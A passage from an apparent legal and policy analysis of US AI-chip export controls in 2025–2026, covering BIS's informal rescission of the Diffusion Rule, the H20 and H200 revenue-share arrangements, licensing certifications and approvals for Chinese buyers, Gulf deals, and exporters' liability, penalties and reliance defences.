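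Liability for past conduct is less settled. BIS has made statements about the legal status of earlier data-centre projects that gave Chinese companies remote access, and Morrison Foerster called some of those statements "contestable". Rescinding the Diffusion Rule also does not automatically excuse sales that broke it while it was in force. BIS could remove the risk of penalties for those sales by stating that it will not penalise anyone whose sales complied with the rules as they stood before January 2025.

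Congress could in principle review the rescission under the CRA too. But a resolution has to reject a whole rule, so it would also remove the new limits on remote access, which many critics of the May 2025 announcement had wanted.

### What the delay cost and what it gained

Not enforcing the Diffusion Rule had benefits. Companies in countries such as India, Poland and Switzerland could buy chips without worrying about national limits, and BIS avoided a large number of new applications when its backlog was already growing. People who thought the worldwide system was necessary will see these effects as drawbacks. The effects would have been the same if BIS had suspended the rule properly.

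BIS had the power to do that at once, because ECRA lets it publish a final rule without advance notice or comments. It used this power for the affiliates rule, which it suspended in November 2025, within two weeks of the truce with China. When that suspension was about to expire a year later, BIS extended it to 10 January 2027 with a short notice, *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026), which listed the exact parts of the regulations affected. A similar notice in May 2025 could have restored the 2023 wording of § 744.23 while BIS worked on a replacement.

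The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had another opportunity to fix the problem in January 2026, when it amended parts 742 and 744 to change its policy on chips such as the H200. The requirement for Chinese-owned buyers had moved from one of these parts to the other, but BIS did not use the amendments to fix the problem.

A press release had the advantage of taking effect immediately, and it let BIS postpone deciding which parts of the Diffusion Rule to keep. BIS also avoided submitting the decision to Congress, though there is no evidence that this was a motive. The loss of experienced rule-writers may explain some of the delay, but restoring one deleted requirement would have taken very little drafting.

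The harm to national security is hard to judge from the estimate of hundreds of thousands of chips. Throughout this period a Chinese company could legally rent B200s from a Malaysian-owned data centre, because BIS did not restrict remote access until November 2026. Some of the subsidiaries would probably have rented the computing power they could not buy. Owning the chips still gave them more control and privacy, and made it easier to move the machines to China later.

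Other harms are clearer. Exporters who followed the published rule risked losing business to competitors who relied on the press release. BIS also made it much harder to punish anyone who knowingly sold B200s to a Chinese subsidiary during those 12 and a half months, because any such seller can now claim to have been confused.

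## Presidential announcements and negotiated terms

Neither a presidential statement nor a BIS press release changes the EAR. On 8 December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chips to approved customers in China. A company that shipped them there the next day without a licence would still have broken the law. Before exports could legally begin, BIS staff had to work out which chips, buyers and conditions the President meant and put them in a rule or licence.

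### The H20 and the 15 per cent share

A letter from BIS stopped Nvidia's H20 sales to China in April 2025. In July, Nvidia said the government had assured it that licences would be granted. In August, Trump said he would allow the sales if the government received 15 per cent of the revenue, and AMD accepted the same terms for its MI308. Dong (2026), in *Trump’s Illegal AI Chip Export Controls, and Who Can Challenge Them*, quotes Trump as wanting Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, "to pay us as a country something".

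The White House announced the arrangement before settling how it would work. Tom's Hardware reported that White House spokeswoman Karoline Leavitt said the Commerce Department was still working out "the legality of it, the mechanics of it". Fortune (2025) reported that Treasury Secretary Bessent was already presenting it as a model for other companies.

The licences seem to have been the only binding documents. Fortune dates the first ones to July, but Nvidia's filing, quoted by Capital Brief, gives August. According to the filing, officials had "expressed an expectation" of 15 per cent but had not published a regulation requiring it. The licences probably didn't mention the payment, since Nvidia would hardly have called a licence condition an expectation. TechRepublic's *Nvidia Awaits Rules on US Plan to Take 15% of China Sales* reports Nvidia's position that it did not have to pay until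 it saw "a true regulatory document".

Nvidia had earned only about $50 million from licensed H20s by its November 2025 filing, according to a summary by Game Industry Library (2025). The government's share would have been about $7.5 million, and it is unclear whether Nvidia paid it.

### Two legal objections and the replies

ECRA forbids any fee "in connection with the submission, processing, or consideration" of a licence application. In a September 2025 letter, members of Congress cited this ban and called the payments unlawful (Office of Rep. Linda Sánchez, 2025). Kendler, a former BIS official, told Export Compliance Daily (2025) that the legal authority was "murky", even if the payments were "side deals outside the licensing process".

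The government's best reply is that the law lists three stages of handling an application and does not mention sales. A company would pay only after receiving its licence and selling some chips. But Trump had made the payment a condition of a favourable decision, which is hard to separate from considering the application. No court appears to have interpreted the provision, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026).

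The other objection is constitutional. The Export Clause says that "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State". The Washington Examiner's *Trump administration pay-to-play tactics on AI chip sales to China?* describes a 1998 case in which the Supreme Court struck down a charge on cargo leaving American ports, although Congress had approved it as a user fee. To count as a user fee, a charge has to roughly match the service the government provides. A 15 per cent share would bring in a hundred times as much from a sale of 100,000 chips as from a sale of 1,000, although reviewing the larger sale doesn't cost BIS a hundred times as much.

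BIS could argue that H20s are not exports "from any State" because Nvidia ships them from Taiwan. Dong, a lawyer who wants someone to challenge the payments in court, concedes that some cases support this reading and that the Supreme Court has not settled the question. This argument would not address another of Dong's objections, that only Congress can authorise a tax. Congress did authorise by statute the registration fee that the State Department charges arms manufacturers.

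### How the government arranged to collect 25 per cent

For the H200, Trump wanted 25 per cent. This time the government published two documents, 37 and 38 days after the announcement. On 14 January 2026 he imposed a 25 per cent tariff on imports of certain advanced chips under Section 232, the law on imports that threaten national security. The next day BIS published its rule allowing case-by-case review of applications to sell such chips to China and Macau. The two work together:

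1. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan.
2. Nvidia brings them into the United States and pays the tariff.
3. An American laboratory tests a sample.
4. Nvidia exports them to China under a licence.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) does not mention the payment in its rule. The tariff exempts chips for American data centres, research, start-ups, consumer products and public agencies, so it falls almost entirely on chips that are about to be re-exported. Nvidia could avoid the tariff by shipping directly from Taiwan, but BIS would then presume that it should refuse the licence.

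ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* suggests that the tariff may be a way to collect the money without breaking ECRA's ban on fees. The government had no statute to cite for the H20, but it can cite Section 232 for this tariff. In February 2026 the Supreme Court held that a different law, on economic emergencies, does not authorise tariffs, but noted that Section 232 does authorise duties.

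But Section 232 lets the President "adjust the imports" of a product, and these imports would probably not happen without BIS's testing requirement. The Congressional Research Service observes that a critic could call this "adjusting imports to impose tariffs". Supporters can reply that the tariff might also apply to some chips for domestic use, and that manufacturers could avoid it by making the chips in America.

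Sending the chips through the United States also weakens the government's position under the Constitution's Export Clause, because the chips now leave from an American state. The H200 arrangement is therefore harder to defend on that ground than the H20 deal, though easier to defend against the charge that no statute authorised it.

A court may never decide these questions. Nvidia has little reason to sue, since the government could respond to losing by refusing the licences. Dong argues that rival chipmakers, cloud companies, American customers waiting for chips and states that tax Nvidia could bring a case. The Congressional Research Service is less sure who could. Many of the parties Dong lists would have to show that the licences hurt them and that the government would not have issued the licences without the payment. Two Nvidia shareholders sued the company in Delaware in January 2026,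 but they asked for its records, not an end to the arrangement.

### What exporters must certify, and who can check it

To get case-by-case review, an exporter has to supply nine certifications. BIS says it will "routinely confirm" relevant parts of them by any method it thinks appropriate, but the rule does not assign the work to an office. The last column below is therefore an estimate of who would be able to do it:

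| What the exporter must show | What would confirm it | Who could check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The chip's specifications, confirmed by an independent laboratory | Test data and design details | Licensing engineers |
| Sales to China and Macau of no more than half of American sales | Manufacturers' sales records and export filings | Data analysts |
| No delay to American orders and no diversion of factory capacity | Nvidia's order book and TSMC's production plans | Industry analysts, with the companies' help |
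| No military or blacklisted users, including remote ones | Ownership records, intelligence and usage logs | Enforcement analysts and intelligence agencies |
| Customer screening, a list of certain remote users, and physical security | Inspections and account records in China | Overseas officers, if China admits them |
| No unauthorised transfer of models trained on the chips | Very little that is visible from outside | Probably nobody |

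BIS expected the new policy to add about 100 applications a year and a total of 28.3 hours to applicants' paperwork. That is 17 minutes per application, which seems far too little to document global factory capacity. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) advises exporters to keep production forecasts and capacity reports just to support their claims about capacity.

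#### The 50 per cent limit

The limit caps the total TPP of a chip model sent to China and Macau at half the total shipped to American customers since the model went on sale. If Nvidia had sold 900,000 H200s in the United States, 450,000 could go to China and Macau. Morgan Lewis says this ensures that at least half of the supply serves the American market, but China and Macau's share of the combined total would be at most a third.

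The calculation is easy for one manufacturer selling directly but harder if several server makers apply separately, because each knows only its own sales. BIS would have to keep a running total to stop them from jointly exceeding the limit.

The condition on factory capacity is even harder to verify. According to Dong, Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips use the same TSMC processes as the H200, so a wafer used for one is unavailable for the other. Selling chips that Nvidia already had in stock would divert no capacity, but a new production run almost certainly would unless TSMC had capacity to spare. An electronics engineer can read a datasheet but has no particular way of knowing what TSMC would otherwise have made.

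#### The laboratory test

The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States, do the tests there, and have no financial interest in the sale beyond its fee. It chooses the sample itself and confirms that the chips do not exceed the performance figures in the application.

Checking the total processing performance (TPP) of an H200 should be simple, since it is a mass-produced chip that American engineers know well. The main difficulty is that TPP is a theoretical maximum, and the performance measured in software tests is usually lower. A laboratory that relied on a speed test could therefore pass a chip that was slightly too powerful. The laboratory should also calculate TPP from the chip's design, as a licensing officer can, and find out whether a software update could switch on disabled parts of the chip.

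The rule allows more informal guidance. BIS can withdraw a laboratory's qualification "at any time and for any reason", and may announce the withdrawal on its website or in a letter to an exporter. The withdrawal suspends case-by-case review for every exporter using that laboratory, including any that did not get the letter.

#### Customer checks

The exporter must list intended remote users in China and seven other countries, and any whose ultimate parent company is based in one of them. For a cloud company such as Alibaba, the list could include almost every customer who rents the chips, and it would change daily. BIS could check the names against the Entity List by computer, but finding out whether an unfamiliar software firm in Hangzhou works for the Chinese army requires a Mandarin-speaking analyst and probably some intelligence reporting.

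An exporter can get case-by-case review without providing the certifications when it applies, as long as it promises to submit them before shipment. This is convenient for laboratory results, which may not exist yet, but it allows BIS to approve a sale before seeing evidence about the buyer.

### What BIS approved and what reached China

Nvidia received its first H200 licence in February 2026, for small amounts, according to Newsquawk's *NVIDIA (NVDA) confirms it was granted a US licence in February*. Warren and Meeks, the senior Democrats on the two committees that oversee BIS, read the licence and said it heightened their security concerns, but disclosure rules prevented them from explaining why (Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia's H200 License Stirs Security Concern Among Top Democrats* (2026)).

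The public learned how much BIS had approved only on 19 November, when Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used a power under ECRA to release licensing records. Companies had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). By 11 May BIS had approved 21 applications. Anadolu Agency's *ABD Temsilciler Meclisi, Çin'e yapay zeka çipi ihracatına yönelik lisans bilgilerini yayımladı* (2026) gives figures for four of the buyers:

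| Buyer | Chips requested | Chips approved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alibaba | 948,950 | 75,000 |
| Tencent | 150,000 | 150,000 |
| Baidu | 43,000 | 43,000 |
| BYD | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| All Chinese buyers | Over 3.4 million | 879,868 |

The total covers Nvidia and AMD chips, and the committee's announcement does not give the number of H200s. If all were H200s, the 50 per cent limit would have required evidence of about 1.76 million American sales.

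All four companies are on the Defense Department's 2026 list of alleged Chinese military companies, though some approved buyers were added to it only after BIS had granted the licences, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). The EAR have their own definition of a military end user, which a company on the Pentagon's list may not meet, so the listings do not prove that anyone made a false certification. But BIS's reviewers should have had to explain why their conclusion differed from the Pentagon's.

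Mast's committee also says that Nvidia asked to rely on possible chip-smuggling fronts to help with its sales. Checking such intermediaries takes time, and staff may not have had much. Kessler pressed them to speed up H200 approvals, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. If so, the department handled these applications very differently from the routine ones that other companies say have waited most of a year.

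#### Beijing's limits

For months, few of the approved chips reached China. Kessler told Congress on 14 July that there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). China was restricting imports to reduce its dependence on American technology. James (2026) reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that by August China was letting in a limited number through its own case-by-case licences, and that most of the chips each company was allowed under American rules had to stay outside the mainland.

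Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's generation to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. On 17 November, Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company was no longer shipping them. She did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent (AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026)).

Reuters reported in November that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong pending Beijing's approval, and that several large internet companies had each received about 10,000. American export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, but Beijing treats it as outside the mainland, which may be why the chips ended up there. The 600,000 figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. If the quarter's $2.4 billion had paid for that many chips, each would have cost $4,000, far below any plausible price. Most of the chips must have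 been sold in another period or not yet counted as sales, or the estimate is too high.

The January policy therefore appears to remain available in December 2026, but Nvidia is not using it.

### The agreements with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates

During Trump's visit to the Gulf in May 2025, his administration reached understandings with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates about large purchases of AI chips. The White House published summaries, but the detailed terms are confidential. In November 2025 the Commerce Department announced that it had authorised G42 in Abu Dhabi and Humain in Saudi Arabia to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. It said the approvals depended on strict security and reporting requirements, which it did not publish.

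In July 2026, BIS changed the UAE's status under the EAR. In her Senate Banking Committee letter that month, Warren wrote that the change gave G42 "license-free access to advanced AI chips" despite reported concerns that technology could leak to China. She also noted that UAE officials and entities had invested hundreds of millions of dollars in the Trump family's cryptocurrency businesses.

Warren is a political opponent of the President, and the investments do not prove that he gave anything in return. But because the terms are secret, the administration cannot easily answer her by showing what security commitments it obtained. Other governments can't learn from the terms either. The rule restricting Malaysian buyers, who have needed licences since November 2026, is public, but Malaysia's government cannot read the promises that earned the UAE better treatment.

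Ending a licence requirement also removes the conditions BIS could have attached to the licences. Suppose G42 had promised to keep Chinese engineers out of a data centre and then let them in. BIS could charge it with a violation only if the promise was also part of a licence, a licence exception or a regulation. Otherwise the United States would have to threaten the UAE's new status, a severe penalty for a whole country when one company broke a promise about staffing. An inspector at the site would also need to know about the promise.

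### The affiliates rule

BIS published the affiliates rule on 30 September 2025. Until then, a company on the Entity List could own an unlisted subsidiary that faced no licence requirement of its own. The rule extended the restrictions to companies at least 50 per cent owned by listed firms. If a listed Chinese company owned 60 per cent of a distributor in Penang, an American supplier would need a licence to sell to that distributor, even if BIS did not know it existed.

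The rule applied for about six weeks. On 10 November 2025, after trade talks with China, BIS suspended it for a year (Caixin, *美国暂停50%股权穿透监管规则一年 一家中国实体移出“实体清单”*, 2025). The suspension was later extended, and the restrictions will return on 10 January 2027 unless BIS acts again.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) gives no reason for the two extra months, but China also announced a two-month extension on 9 November 2026, the day the notice took effect. Its commerce ministry extended a suspension of export controls on 16 American entities, which Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) attributes to an agreement in the eighth round of trade talks. The ministry did the same for 11 companies on another blacklist, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension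 of measures on 11 US entities for two months* (2026), which dates the talks to 20–23 September.

BIS's extension was almost certainly part of the same bargain, since the dates match. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) also links it to the truce. An American exporter could find the exact legal change in the Federal Register but had to read Chinese state media to understand what might happen in January.

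### Flexibility without unwritten terms

There is a reasonable case for letting the President adjust controls quickly. Chip exports affect alliances and trade as well as military power, and ECRA ties the controls to foreign policy. A control the President can suspend is useful in a negotiation, as China's matching suspensions show. Private terms may also be stricter than public ones, since a government might accept American inspectors more readily if it doesn't have to announce them.

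Bargaining can also weaken the controls. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* reports that the United States used to reject Chinese attempts to trade concessions for changes to security decisions, and that some former officials worry it no longer does. If China expects the controls to be negotiable, it has a reason to impose new restrictions of its own and then offer to lift them.

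BIS cannot enforce unwritten terms evenly. If Nvidia had refused to pay its 15 per cent, BIS could not have charged it under any published provision, but officials could have delayed its next licence without giving a reason. A smaller chipmaker with no access to the White House would not have known what to offer. Nvidia warned investors that the payments could benefit competitors outside the arrangement.

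Such terms also escape most forms of review. GAO could treat BIS's announcement about the AI Diffusion Rule as a rule because BIS is an agency. The Congressional Review Act uses the APA's definition of an agency, which the Supreme Court held in 1992 does not include the President. GAO would therefore probably have to wait for BIS to act on a presidential statement before it had a rule to review.

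The President's need for speed doesn't justify leaving terms unwritten. BIS published the H200 rule within six weeks of Trump's announcement, and suspended the affiliates rule even faster after the truce. Neither document prevented Trump from changing his mind later. The administration could publish how many chips each Gulf company may buy, what kinds of inspection the company has accepted and the penalty if the company breaks its promises, while keeping each site's security plans secret.

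In January 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a bill that would let Congress review sales of advanced AI chips much as it reviews arms sales, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Seeks Say Over AI Chip Sales After Nvidia’s China Win* (2026). Under such a law, lawmakers could have examined the plan to sell Tencent 150,000 chips before BIS approved it, instead of reading about it at least six months afterwards. The review would slow urgent sales, and lawmakers would still depend on BIS's engineers and analysts to tell them whether the exporter's certifications were true.

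## How companies comply when the rule is unsettled

A seller whose customer wants delivery this quarter can't wait for GAO or Congress to work out what a press release means. Suppose that in the earlier example of the December 2025 order for 64 B200 servers, the seller doesn't know who owns the Malaysian buyer. The buyer is two years old, its registered shareholders are a local businessman and a British Virgin Islands company, and its sales manager says it has no Chinese parent.

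The seller doesn't need a licence if the sales manager is right, but the published text requires one if the ultimate parent is Chinese. Only BIS's May 2025 press release suggests that nobody will enforce that requirement.

### The seller's options

The costs below assume that the servers are already built and sell for $400,000 each, or $25.6 million in total, and that the seller makes a 10 per cent profit and borrows at 8 per cent.

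| Choice | Likely cost | Legal exposure if the parent is Chinese |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ship at once | None at first | A violation, perhaps a reckless one |
| Investigate the owners, then ship | Perhaps $50,000 and a few weeks | Still a violation if the search misses the parent, but a less serious one |
| Apply for a licence | $350,000 in interest over 62 days, or $1.7 million over 300 | None if the seller waits for the decision |
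| Ask for an advisory opinion | $170,000 in interest over 30 days | None if the seller waits and follows the answer |
| Wait for BIS to clarify the rule | Probably the sale | None |

BIS's average wait in 2025 was 62 days, but a third of the firms in the CSIS survey reported average waits of more than 300 days. A company unsure whether a sale needs a licence can apply to find out, because BIS normally returns the application if none is needed. But the customer may buy elsewhere while the company waits.

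An advisory opinion should be quicker. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) commits to answering within 30 days in *§ 750.2 Processing of Classification Requests and Advisory Opinions*. The seller has to ask in writing and supply all the information it has about the parties. BIS could then explain whether its press release covers Chinese-owned buyers, but it might not be able to establish who owns this one. The request also creates a record of the seller's doubts, which would look bad if the seller shipped before BIS replied.

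A rough calculation shows why a seller might be tempted to ship. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that the parent is Chinese and, if it is, a 20 per cent chance that BIS eventually fines the seller the full value of the order. The expected fine is $1.5 million (0.3 × 0.2 × $25.6 million), less than the $2.6 million profit. Torres Trade Law quotes Kessler as complaining that too many businesses "viewed export controls as a cost of doing business".

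The calculation leaves out prison and a possible BIS ban on the company's exports, which could ruin a server maker. If a search of company records and a few direct questions reduced the chance of a hidden Chinese parent to 5 per cent, the expected fine would fall by about $1.3 million, many times the cost of the search. The seller should therefore investigate first, and apply for a licence if it still can't identify the ultimate owner.

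### Liability without knowledge

BIS can fine a company that didn't know it was breaking the rules. The federal appeals court in Washington accepted this in *Iran Air v. Kugelman* (1993), and in the 2022 FedEx case it allowed BIS to apply the same strict liability to a company that helps someone else commit a violation. A criminal conviction requires wilfulness, which broadly means knowing that the conduct was unlawful.

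Some EAR provisions apply only if the exporter has "knowledge" of a particular fact, such as who the end user is. Under § 772.1, knowledge includes being aware of a high probability that the fact is true, and BIS can infer that awareness from evidence that a company consciously disregarded what it knew or deliberately avoided finding out. A seller that told its staff not to ask about the British Virgin Islands company would probably count as having knowledge.

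Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports* explains that the original requirement for Chinese-owned buyers, in § 744.23, applied only if the exporter had knowledge of the buyer's headquarters or parent. In May 2026, BIS said it was still enforcing the requirement and cited § 742.6, which has no such condition. The difference matters a great deal to a seller that is unsure who owns its customer.

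In December 2025, a careful lawyer could have assumed that the 2023 requirement survived in its original form, and that an honest seller who had checked the ownership would not be liable. Under BIS's later guidance, that seller is liable if the check missed a Chinese parent. Hogan Lovells warns of strict liability "moving forward". BIS would have a much weaker case for applying strict liability to sales made before the guidance.

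### How large a fine

The maximum civil fine for this sale is twice its value, or $51.2 million. BIS's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 766*, its guidelines for settling civil cases, provides lower starting points for less serious violations and for companies that report themselves:

| Type of case | Seller reports the violation | BIS finds it another way |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Not egregious | Up to $12.8 million | Up to $25.6 million |
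| Egregious | Up to $25.6 million | Up to $51.2 million |

BIS then adjusts the figure for factors such as the company's cooperation, compliance programme and past record. It may also impose no fine. According to the guidelines, many violations result from "a good-faith misinterpretation" or simple carelessness, and BIS can often close these cases or send a warning letter.

That leniency applies only if there are no aggravating factors. One such factor is harm to national security, which BIS would surely allege if B200s had gone to a Chinese-owned company. Another is that the company was, or should have been, "on notice" that its conduct was unlawful.

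A company that disputes the charges also risks facing more of them. If a case settles before BIS files formal charges, BIS generally charges only the most serious violation in each transaction. If there is no settlement, BIS reserves the right to bring every charge it can. This is one reason so few disagreements about what the EAR mean reach a judge.

Congress may raise the maximum penalties. *Congressman Keith Self Introduces Bill to Strengthen Enforcement* (2025), from Self's office, describes a bill that would increase the maximum from twice the value of the transaction to four times, or $102.4 million for this sale. The bill would also raise the statute's alternative maximum from $300,000 to $1.2 million per violation. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 44 to 0 in April 2026, according to the U.S. House of Representatives' *H.R. 5853* (2025).

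### What a later administration could do

The government has five years, until December 2030, to bring a case over a sale made in December 2025. The next President takes office in January 2029, so a new administration would have almost two years to prosecute or fine a company that had relied on the previous administration's leniency.

A bill in the House would extend the statute of limitations for export control violations to ten years in both civil and criminal cases (Congressman Ryan Mackenzie's office's *Mackenzie, Castro Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Strengthen Export Control Enforcement* (2026)). The committee that approved the penalty bill approved this one unanimously on the same day. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, proposed a Senate version in August (U.S. Senate's *To provide for a ten-year statute of limitations for export control violations* (2026)). David Peters, the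 head of Export Enforcement, supports the change, according to Sheppard Mullin.

A longer limitation period might well cover sales that companies have already made. Congress doubled the period for economic sanctions from five to ten years in April 2024, and the Treasury applied the change to every violation that was still less than five years old. If the same approach applied to export controls, the government could bring a case over the December 2025 sale until December 2035.

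The extra time would help investigators, who can take years to unravel smuggling networks. It would also make unclear rules riskier for companies. Ten years after a sale, the compliance officer who interpreted the press release may have left the company, and the BIS official who answered a question about it may have left the government. The EAR require exporters to keep most records for only five years. A company that relied on an informal statement should keep a dated copy longer, particularly since BIS has changed the wording of a press release on its website without announcing the change.

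### Whether to report a violation

Suppose the seller shipped, then learns in June 2026 that the buyer's ultimate parent is in Hangzhou. BIS pointed companies to the EAR's voluntary self-disclosure procedure, § 764.5, in its May 2026 guidance. Greenberg Traurig's *'Enforcement Pause' Has Limits* suggests that companies review recent sales and consider disclosing any problems.

Disclosing a violation halves the starting point for a fine, while deliberately concealing a significant one is an aggravating factor. Disclosure can also lead to a faster resolution. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Higher Penalties, Other Measures Seek to Incentivize Export Compliance* describes a policy of closing cases about minor or technical mistakes within 60 days. More serious disclosures are assigned an agent and a government lawyer, and a disclosure involving $25.6 million of B200s would almost certainly be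 treated as serious.

Companies that disclose their own violations can still be fined. After Bosch disclosed its sales to Huawei, the Justice Department declined to prosecute, which Holland & Knight (2026) describe as the first such decision by its National Security Division under a policy revised that March. BIS still fined the company. It also fined Exyte, an engineering company that had disclosed supplying ordinary EAR99 items to SMIC's Beijing subsidiary, although Torres Trade Law thought the disclosure had reduced the penalty.

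The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke warns that if BIS gets tougher on companies that report themselves, more of them may fix problems without disclosing them. BIS would then lose cases that its agents might never find.

A seller that openly relied on the press release should probably disclose the sale. It has a believable explanation, the criminal risk is low, and BIS may learn about the sale anyway from the buyer, a rival or the seller's former employees. The decision is harder for a seller that ignored warning signs, because its emails would help BIS prove knowledge.

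### Fair notice

If BIS brings a case, the seller could argue that it had no fair warning of what the law required. In *General Electric v. EPA* (1995), the federal appeals court in Washington accepted the Environmental Protection Agency's interpretation of a rule on disposing of toxic chemicals but cancelled General Electric's fine, because a company reading the rules in good faith could not have identified that interpretation with "ascertainable certainty". The agency could still apply the interpretation in future.

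The closest case to the chip seller's is *ExxonMobil v. Mnuchin* (2019), a sanctions case. In 2014 the Treasury blacklisted Igor Sechin, the head of the Russian oil company Rosneft, but not Rosneft itself. Exxon then made contracts with Rosneft that Sechin signed. It pointed to White House and Treasury statements that the sanctions targeted Sechin's personal wealth and did not prohibit business with the company. The Treasury fined Exxon $2 million. A federal court in Texas cancelled the fine because the Treasury had not given fair notice that Sechin's signature alone would make the contracts illegal.

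The seller's position differs from Exxon's because § 742.6 plainly required a licence for the B200s, whereas Exxon argued that the sanctions rules themselves were unclear. The seller's uncertainty was about whether BIS still meant to enforce the requirement. A court might decide that fair notice protects people from obscure laws but does not entitle them to continued leniency.

The seller could reply that BIS told the whole industry to disregard the rule containing the requirement, then took a year to explain that part of it still applied. BIS's guidance acknowledged that companies had been asking about this, and Greenberg Traurig refer to "industry-wide confusion". That is good evidence that the seller's mistake was reasonable. The argument would be strongest if the seller had checked the buyer's ownership and been deceived, because it would then have had no warning of either the Chinese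 parent or BIS's view that honest ignorance was no excuse.

A company can get a court to consider this argument because ECRA's exemption from the APA does not cover civil penalties. But the company first has to go through BIS's hearing process, in which the Under Secretary reviews the administrative law judge's decision. An Under Secretary appointed by a different President might have little sympathy for a company that relied on Kessler's press release.

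### Reliance on what an official said

The seller could also argue that the government cannot punish people for doing what officials told them was allowed. This defence works best in criminal cases. In *Raley v. Ohio* (1959), the Supreme Court overturned the convictions of witnesses who had refused to answer questions after a state commission told them they had the right to refuse. In *United States v. Pennsylvania Industrial Chemical Corporation* (1973), the Court held that a company accused of polluting a river should have been allowed to show that official regulations had misled it about what the law prohibited.

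In civil cases, courts very rarely hold the government to an official's mistaken advice. In *Heckler v. Community Health Services* (1984), the Supreme Court ruled that a health-care provider had to repay public money it had received after following a government contractor's advice. One reason was that the provider had relied on spoken advice and never got an answer in writing.

How well these defences would protect the chip seller depends largely on the form of the statement:

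| What the seller relied on | Against a criminal charge | Against a civil fine |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Press release of May 2025 | Strong, unless emails show that the seller knew a licence was still required | Uncertain, but a good argument for a smaller fine |
| Published guidance that covers the seller's facts | Very strong | Fairly strong for sales made while it was in force |
| Written advisory opinion | Very strong if the seller disclosed all the facts | Strong, on the same condition |
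| Telephone call | Useful evidence of good faith if the seller made a note at the time | Very weak |

These are estimates, because no published chip case appears to have been decided on a company's reliance on a press release, FAQ or guidance note. The telephone call is the easiest to assess because, under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 748.1 General provisions*, the bureau gives a formal opinion only in response to a complete written request. A company therefore can't claim that it mistook a conversation for a formal opinion.

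A company with enough bargaining power can ask the government for a written promise not to enforce the rule against it. In 2025, after Congress had effectively banned TikTok, Apple and Google put the app back in their American stores only once they had letters from the Attorney General giving up any Justice Department claims against them. Lawyers have questioned whether the Attorney General can do that, but the companies at least had a written promise addressed to them, and BIS gave chip sellers nothing similar.

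### How BIS has treated honest mistakes

The Applied Materials settlement is the best recent evidence of how BIS responds when a company misreads the rules. BIS imposed the maximum fine even though the company's staff believed that its machines counted as Korean products. That belief may have been sincere, but it was also convenient because it allowed the company to keep selling to a blacklisted customer. An exporter that adopts an unusual interpretation because it would allow such sales should ask BIS first.

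Edwards notes in *BIS's 2026 Enforcement Agenda Takes Shape* that BIS is also pursuing highly technical matters, such as record-keeping and how companies calculate the share of American content in a foreign product. Brent Carlson and Michael Huneke said in BRG's *Clarity Amid Trade Compliance Confusion* (2025) that BIS was adopting a broader interpretation of "knowledge". They advise companies on export controls, so they have an interest in emphasising the danger, but the Cadence case a few months later supported their view.

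Informal statements therefore help BIS more than they help exporters. BIS can use a guidance note to show that a company knew about a risk, but a company that follows the note is not guaranteed protection. Companies are not protected when BIS says nothing, either. Under ECRA, Americans need a licence to support certain foreign weapons and military intelligence activities, even if BIS never notifies them of the requirement (U.S. Code, 2023).

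### Fewer people to ask

Exporters used to settle many doubts by calling a licensing officer or asking a question at a BIS seminar. That has become harder as fines have risen. CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* (September 2026) found that government training and outreach had slowed, and concluded that companies needed effective compliance programmes more than ever. Two months later, Powers's *Mind the Gap* (2026) also observed that BIS had reduced its contact with industry, and called for steps to keep the compliance burden manageable.

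Sheppard Mullin mentions reports that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) told licensing staff not to discuss cases informally with applicants, and not to comment at all on the 2025 licence holds. But BIS told Congress in February 2026 that the extra money it had just received would pay for "more outreach to the business community", among other things (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026). Outreach by enforcement agents can warn a company about suspicious buyers, but agents are not usually the right people to explain how to calculate a chip's performance density.

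BIS has sensible reasons to limit informal contact. Two officers may give different answers to the same question, and well-connected companies get more of their time. A spoken answer also makes an exporter feel safer than it is, since it would hardly help in a civil case. But if 20 companies call about the same paragraph in one week, the paragraph probably needs rewriting, and BIS won't find that out if nobody takes the calls.

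Timura and Toussaint see an opportunity in the upheaval. They think BIS's new leaders may be unusually open to proposals for simpler rules, and that exporters may win approvals by explaining how a sale would serve the administration's priorities, such as spreading American AI technology abroad. This is probably good advice for a large chip company, but a small distributor has less to offer the administration. Timura and Toussaint also note that the affiliates rule, which took effect on one day's notice, fell especially hard on smaller firms.

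Even members of Congress have struggled to find out what BIS is enforcing. In July 2026, Senator Warren requested documents about the foundry rule under an ECRA provision that requires BIS to provide them. According to the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Invokes Power Under Statute* (2026), Kessler had failed to confirm whether BIS was enforcing the worldwide licence requirement the rule depended on.

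### Expiry dates and a right to rely

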